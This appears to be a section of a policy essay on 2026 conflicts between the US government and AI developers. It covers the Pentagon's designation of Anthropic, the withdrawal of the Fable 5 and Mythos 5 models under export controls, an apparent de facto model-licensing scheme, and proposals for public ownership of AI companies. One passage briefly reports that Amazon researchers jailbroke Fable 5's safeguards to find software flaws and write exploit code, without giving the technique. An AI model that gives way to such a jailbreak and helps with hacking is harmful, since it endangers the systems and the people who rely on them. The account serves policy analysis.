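Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so these rulings do not decide whether the government could compel a developer to retrain its model. They also leave open whether the Pentagon can legally analyze purchased data on Americans in bulk, the use Anthropic feared most. No one in either case argued that the government should own Claude or decide when Anthropic releases a model, so the ownership and release forms of the claim did not come up.

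Congress could change the outcome by adding a few words to the statutes. If it added "adversary" to the 2018 law, or excluded limits that a supplier states openly in its contract, Henderson's view would prevail. If it added "any person" and "manipulate" to the 2010 law, most of Lin's reasoning about the statute would no longer apply, though her rulings on free speech and due process would stand.

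### The rehearing request and the removal of Claude

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quoted the company's complaint that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. A week later Panetta, former security officials and Catholic theologians filed in support, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

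The court had not answered the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. The split vote and the breadth of Katsas's definition make the prediction plausible, though three cases are a small sample. The court appears not to have decided on the request by early December.

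Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law has remained in force since March. That month the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days, or by early September, and to write the ban into current and future contracts. It is unclear how far the removal has gone. Krumins and Ligon report that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but government lawyers told Lin over the summer that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that the removal is complete.

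Contractors may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that cannot easily prove which of its work involved Claude may find it cheaper to drop the model everywhere. This would give Hegseth part of the boycott that his lawyers admit he had no power to order.

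## Government control over the release of models, April to December 2026

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. Until then, officials and Anthropic had mostly argued about how the armed forces may use models they had bought. Mythos raised the question of who should have such a model at all. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials justified their actions by citing hackers and foreign militaries, and did not argue that companies have no right to decide on a release.

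### Mythos and the agencies that used it

Mythos can find security holes in software, which could help a bank fix its systems or a thief break into them. Anthropic therefore shared the model only with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that wider distribution was too risky, as Fortune (2026) reported. These organizations were supposed to repair their software before hackers had anything comparable. But Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that outsiders gained access to Mythos without permission in April, using information from a data breach.

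Government agencies wanted Mythos too. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, but the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos in offensive operations. Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026) described an exemption for Mythos from the Pentagon's ban on most Anthropic products. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that the rest of the government was "kind of quietly walking back" what the Pentagon had done. Trump's June memorandum on military AI later gave agencies a formal way to make such exceptions.

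These arrangements undercut the Pentagon's finding that Anthropic's models endangered the systems they ran on. They may also help explain the alarm about release, because an agency that had used Mythos to attack others' networks knew what the model could do to American networks.

### The June 2 order

In May the White House drafted an order that would have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The president pulled it on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would hinder American companies in competing with Chinese models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). On June 2 he signed a new version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which cut the 90 days to 30.

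Under this order, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building a model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to the first outside users, called "trusted partners", whom it can choose together with officials. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days.

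All of this is voluntary. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the dangers. Federal systems holding sensitive details about models could also attract attackers.

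CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described the order as a sign that the administration still had "little appetite to regulate" the industry. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued that the order really set up involuntary preapproval, and repeated the argument later that month in the think tank's *What Should Be Done* (2026). CSIS read the text more accurately, but the Commerce Department's actions ten days after the signing fit the preapproval interpretation better.

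### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block its use for hacking. The company had tested the safeguards with the government. A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release, according to a Reuters story carried by teiss.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. They used it to identify software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them, and Amazon told the government. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended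 Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not tell foreign nationals from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

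David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's side on X the next day, writing that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. He added that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could not credibly dismiss a way of unlocking one. The government's strongest argument is that a company earning money from a model is badly placed to judge whether to withdraw it. Officials may also have known things that Anthropic did not. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that nobody had raised this in its conversations with officials about the jailbreak.

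Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

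Anthropic seems to have been right about how serious this jailbreak was. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). But Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This gives some support to Sacks's complaint that Anthropic should have offered a fix sooner, though it could hardly have done so in 90 minutes.

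Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, told Breaking Defense that the action "still smacks of an ongoing vendetta" even if the security concern was real. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The day after the letter, Hegseth made that denial harder to believe by posting that every passing day proved his department right to have thrown Anthropic out. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later supports Sacks's denial, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. Anthropic had received an order rather than a request, but the government says Anthropic had already turned down a request.

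### Export law as a recall power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for exports the government considers risky. He said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

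The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained why this use of the law was new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or code. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but he required a license for every foreigner. One Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

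On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the public notice process that Congress requires before the Commerce Department controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and who would decide when Fable could return. If Lutnick skipped a required process, he can't rely on Congress's authority for what he did, however dangerous the model was.

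The controls ended in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to approved organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said in a post, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that it would begin restoring access the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for current and future releases. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane noted that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

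OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day of Lutnick's first concession. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but the government asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names the company had shared with officials. OpenAI agreed but argued that this process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

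### From a voluntary scheme to a license

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, called the result a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". Adam Conner is a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and had made the case at length in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). A scheme that companies may decline can work as a license in the following way:

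1. A developer with a powerful new model can't be sure whether the scheme covers it, because the test is classified. It has to ask the government.
2. Officials examine the model and may ask the developer to delay it or offer it first to users they have approved. Under the June order, the developer is free to refuse.
3. If the developer refuses, Commerce can send it a letter requiring an export license, with criminal penalties for ignoring it. A developer that cannot sort its users by nationality then has to withdraw the model from Americans as well.
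4. A recall costs much more than a delay, since customers may already have built products on the model. The developer therefore agrees to the request, and Commerce never has to send the letter.

Conner considers GPT-5.6 an example. OpenAI accepted a limit it disliked just after watching Anthropic lose two models. OpenAI explained that a limited preview offered the strongest path to a broad release. That is a reason to cooperate willingly, but it makes sense only if OpenAI thought the government could delay the release. Conner's inference therefore seems right, although OpenAI might have agreed even if Anthropic had not lost its models.

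This arrangement gives developers less protection than an ordinary license would. A drug company can normally rely on an approval once it has one, and regulators must give reasons for rejecting a drug. Anthropic reportedly had the government's approval for Fable 5 and lost the model three days after launch. Just Security observed that the president could not lawfully create a mandatory permit system without a statute, and predicted that courts would quickly block one. But Lutnick had a statute to cite, and he lifted the controls after 18 days. Most courts take longer than that to decide a case, so a developer might lose its customers even if it eventually won.

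The scheme has limits. It works best on companies that run their models on their own servers or in the cloud, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Shanahan expected open models to have abilities like Mythos's within a few months. If developers learned to verify their users' nationality, a letter like Lutnick's would cut off their foreign customers but would no longer keep a model from Americans.

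### The reasons officials gave

*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House's summary of the June order, lists the order's aims as better cybersecurity, safer infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, and Sacks wrote about a cyberweapon and a company that would not repair it.

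These reasons differ from the release form of the legitimacy claim, which is the objection that Anthropic made the decision alone. That objection would remain even if a model had unbreakable safeguards and adversaries could not get hold of it, but these reasons would all disappear. IAPP reported that a senior White House official told Politico the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. Officials who begged Anthropic to withdraw its product, and then said that "the ball is in Anthropic's court", were treating the decision as the company's to make until there was an emergency.

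Trump used a version of the argument about democratic accountability in his June 5 memorandum on military AI, but he did not extend it to model releases. He may have avoided it there because it leads naturally to a permanent regulator, and he had promised the industry less regulation. His 2025 Action Plan had left decisions about releases to developers.

Officials also cited China as a reason both for and against restricting models. In May, Trump rejected a longer review, reportedly because of competition with Chinese developers. Two American models were taken off the market in June, partly out of fear that China would get hold of them.

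Anthropic came closer to the release form than any of these officials did. In its June 12 statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that Lutnick's order met none of these conditions.

### Unpublished rules

In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered, but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask for information about it, according to the Center for American Progress. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

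This secrecy weakens the argument that elected officials should decide because voters can hold them to account. Voters can remove a president, but they can't judge whether officials applied a rule fairly if they have never seen the rule. Conner described two abuses that could happen in secret, though he did not claim that either had. The administration could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or it could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Tech Policy Press added that secret, case-by-case decisions strengthen the intelligence agencies and a few powerful companies while keeping everyone else uninformed.

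Some secrecy is defensible. A developer that knew the test could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. These risks would justify hiding the test questions, but not the whole framework. The administration does not appear to have publicly answered the objection with this or any other argument. Another article in Tech Policy Press suggested that the government publish the level of ability that triggers a review and keep the tests classified. Export rules for computer hardware already use public measures such as processor speed. Deadlines and a right of appeal would reveal even less about the tests.

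Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. He wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, provided that they disclose the restriction, that courts can review it and perhaps that Congress can override it. Under such a law, elected legislators would write the rules and voters could read them, which would meet the demand behind the release form much better than the present arrangement.

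Members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. The framework still appears to be unpublished. Developers still own their models, though calls for government stakes in them grew during the year. The Commerce Department has not given up the power it used in June.

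## Calls for public ownership and the replies, 2026

In June 2026, the month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of every large AI company. President Trump said the government might take smaller stakes, and in the fall the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for seizing the companies outright. Sanders and Ackerman both argued that executives have no right to control AI, while Trump talked mostly about money. By early December the government did not appear to have taken a share in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Sanders's bill still appeared to be in committee.

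### Half of every large AI company

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced his plan in the Senate on June 1 and gave two reasons for it. He said in *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (Sanders, 2026) that the "Big Tech oligarchs" who run AI companies "do not have the right to determine the future of humanity". He also argued that AI models learned from everyone's books, songs and social media posts, so everyone should share the wealth the models create.

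The first reason is close to the legitimacy claim. It would hold even if the executives were kind and China had no AI program. But Sanders objected to private control over the economy, democracy and daily life, and did not mention weapons or the armed forces. His argument therefore depends on the forecast that AI will change almost everything, not on the forecast that it will decide wars.

The Senate bill he introduced on June 18, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, relies more on the argument about wealth. Most of its findings concern uncredited creative work and public funds like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil. The bill would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI chips, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A maker of warehouse robots could owe half its shares, even if its products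 mattered little in war. If the bill were meant to keep decisive weapons out of private hands, it would select companies by how dangerous their models are.

Each company would pay in new shares. One with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, so its existing owners would keep all their shares but own only half the company. It would have to do this for every class of share, so a founder with extra votes could not use them to keep control. Companies like Google would first have to split off their AI business. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimated that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in the country more than $1,000.

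A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, but could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority but could not pass one alone.

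This would not give Defense Secretary Hegseth what he wanted from Anthropic. The commission would be outside the military chain of command, and only one of its seats is for a representative of public safety or national security. It could vote, over the Pentagon's objection, to keep a ban on autonomous weapons. Hegseth would then face a supplier that still limited military use, even though the public owned half of it.

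The bill has had little support in Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since Sanders introduced it and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. If it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

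### Trump's interest and OpenAI's offer

In July, Mike Masnick accused Republicans of hypocrisy in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). He cited a series of remarks by Trump and a reported offer from OpenAI, but no Republican bill, and there does not appear to have been one.

On June 5 Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the AI companies. He suggested that people might receive dividends and would then like AI better (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). In his memorandum on military AI, dated the same day, Trump appealed to the democratic process behind the chain of command. He evidently had this argument about accountability available, but he did not use it to justify owning shares.

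Trump's officials also treated the question as one of distributing money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Fortune (2026) noted that the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributed Trump's interest to "a dealmaker's eye for profit". Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wanted the government to force AI companies to hand over 50% of their equity, according to Fortune.

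Republican senators were less enthusiastic. In Semafor's *Debatable*, Mike Rounds of South Dakota worried that the government would be tied to one company when a better one emerged. Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed "big government owning Big Tech", though he was open to Sanders's broader idea. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, liked the proposal for government stakes.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been suggesting public stakes to the administration since early 2025. On July 2, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described very preliminary talks about giving the government 5% of the company. Less than a week earlier, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Masnick cited a CNBC estimate that the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. OpenAI presented the idea as a way for the public to share in the gains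 from AI. Masnick thought Trump was demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies.

Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). At the end of September, TIME asked Trump whether he would nationalize the frontier labs, and he said no. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

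### Ackerman's call for seizure

The news outlet Zeteo published Ackerman's column calling for nationalization on October 30. Many readers took it as a call for a bailout, since governments that nationalize an industry often pay its owners a great deal, as France did in the 1980s. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners of a weapon of mass destruction should get nothing. He called this "a sovereignty question" that the people must win, and suggested using the Defense Production Act.

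Ackerman's claim about sovereignty is the ownership form of the legitimacy claim, and he makes it without appealing to China. He also expects AI to destroy white-collar jobs, thinks its investors have inflated a bubble that threatens the economy, and regards the executives as con men. These are weaker grounds for public ownership, because unemployment benefits, financial regulation or more honest executives could address them but would not answer the claim about sovereignty.

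Ackerman's plan faces a serious legal obstacle. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The original Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed the president to requisition property, with compensation, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The government would therefore need a new statute to seize a company, and courts would almost certainly still require payment.

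### What a share would let the government decide

Trump's usual example is Intel. In August 2025 the Commerce Department invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker for just under 10% of its shares, using money most of which the government had already awarded to Intel as grants. Intel announced that the government would have no seat on its board and would vote with the board, with limited exceptions. The government can therefore profit from Intel but has almost no formal say in what the company makes or who it sells to.

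A golden share gives its holder special rights, such as a veto over certain decisions, and need not carry a claim on profits. The government required one in 2025 before it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. U.S. Steel now needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or transfer production abroad, for example.

| Arrangement at an AI developer | Say over releases | Say over military use | Who acts for the public |
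| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minority stake on Intel's terms | None | None | Commerce Department |
| Golden share | Veto, if the terms include one | Veto over new usage restrictions, if the terms include one | President |
| Sanders's 50% | Can block a release put to a vote | Can block a policy put to a vote | Independent commission |
| Full nationalization | Full control | Full control | Officials named by law |

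A minority stake would not satisfy someone who holds the ownership form of the claim, because the company would still own the model and decide what to do with it. A golden share could help the Pentagon more than a much larger ordinary holding, because if a developer needed the president's consent to restrict military use, the president could refuse. But that veto could not make engineers train Claude to fly a drone. A government that owned the whole company could order the work and replace managers who refused, though the engineers could still quit.

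Even a stake with no formal power could create a conflict of interest. Axios pointed out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. To protect its investment, the government might approve a model too early or treat a competitor more harshly. The conflict is a bigger problem now that officials can in effect stop a release, and it could lead to the same kind of favoritism that Adam Conner feared from secret release rules.

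Officials could also use that power to obtain shares. Unlike Intel, AI developers had no large federal grants to convert into shares, but they need to be able to release their models. The Congressional Research Service notes that Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to share revenue with the government in exchange for permission to export chips. There is no public evidence that officials proposed a similar exchange to OpenAI, but people might suspect one because of the timing of OpenAI's offer.

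### The case against government ownership

Adam Thierer makes the free-market case against nationalization in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns companies outright, from "soft" nationalization through equity stakes or profit sharing. He rejects both because they share the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that companies find out what works by trying different things and sometimes failing, and that if the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches deserved support. In his view, general taxes and regulations could address most worries about AI without government ownership.

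Thierer's argument is strong against government stakes meant to share wealth, since a tax can raise money without putting officials on a company's board. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* likewise warned that government directors would create perverse incentives. But Thierer probably goes too far in treating every stake as control. A 5% holding on Intel's terms would raise money and leave technical decisions to the company.

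Thierer also leaves the legitimacy claim mostly unanswered. Someone who thinks no company should possess a decisive weapon can accept that companies would build it faster and better, and still object. To answer that objection, Thierer would have to show that frontier AI isn't a decisive weapon, or that regulation gives voters enough control over it. His preference for general rules is a start on the second argument.

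The computer security expert Bruce Schneier and his coauthor agreed with Sanders that AI's most urgent risk is the concentration of power among tech oligarchs, but they preferred a different remedy (*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Schneier on Security, 2026).

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, raised an objection more directly about legitimacy. In a June 5 post on X, he warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He said a government that owned AI could use it to watch Americans, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behavior. Sacks thought beating China would be worthless if the United States ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

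This extends Hadshar and Davidson's worry about a single national project, since a government that controls what voters read and knows what they say can make elections much less meaningful. Sanders's bill has some protections against this. No more than four commissioners could be affiliated with the same party, the commission would publish its votes, and it could not use them to coordinate rival companies. Even so, it would hold half of every large developer, so those companies would be less independent of the government than they are now. Ackerman's proposal is more exposed to the objection, because it would give the companies to the current administration if it were adopted soon.

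### Do developers' warnings supply the premise?

Sacks also blamed the companies for the popularity of Sanders's idea. He wrote that AI executives had advertised enormous risks without explaining the benefits, and that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". A week later he made a similar argument against Anthropic, citing the company's own lobbying over Mythos.

This account of why people want nationalization is largely right. Thierer links the latest calls for it to Anthropic's warning that Mythos was too powerful for immediate public release. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

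But these warnings are about different dangers, and few support the second step of the legitimacy claim, that frontier AI is or soon will be decisive military power. Forecasts of mass unemployment, which Sacks mainly had in mind, are a reason to tax AI companies and help workers. The Mythos warning about hackers is a reason to control releases. If AI might kill everyone because nobody can control it, buying the company would not give the government control either, so Hubinger's estimate is a better argument for slowing or stopping AI development than for public ownership.

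Altman described the most fitting warning in March, when he said the industry had told officials that its technology would decide geopolitical conflicts. An executive who says this can't also insist that AI is an ordinary commercial product. The statement is still only weak evidence that AI will decide wars, because although Altman knows his models well, he benefits when investors and generals think they are powerful. Ackerman recognizes this problem without resolving it. He wonders whether the labs are building "an extinction machine or simply engaged in now-routine fraud", but if it is fraud, there is no weapon to seize. The NSA's reported use of Mythos in offensive operations is better evidence that AI has military value, because the agency had no product to sell. It shows that the model is a useful but not a decisive weapon.

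A developer who gives such a warning must accept some public control, but not necessarily public ownership. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear law, which is consistent with its warning about Mythos. Punishing companies for their warnings would also discourage them from speaking openly. Sacks observed in June that Altman and Amodei had begun to walk back their predictions of mass job losses, and Ma noted that both were preparing to sell shares to the public. If a company could lose half its stock for a frank warning, executives would have another reason to keep quiet, and officials would have to find out about the dangers for themselves.
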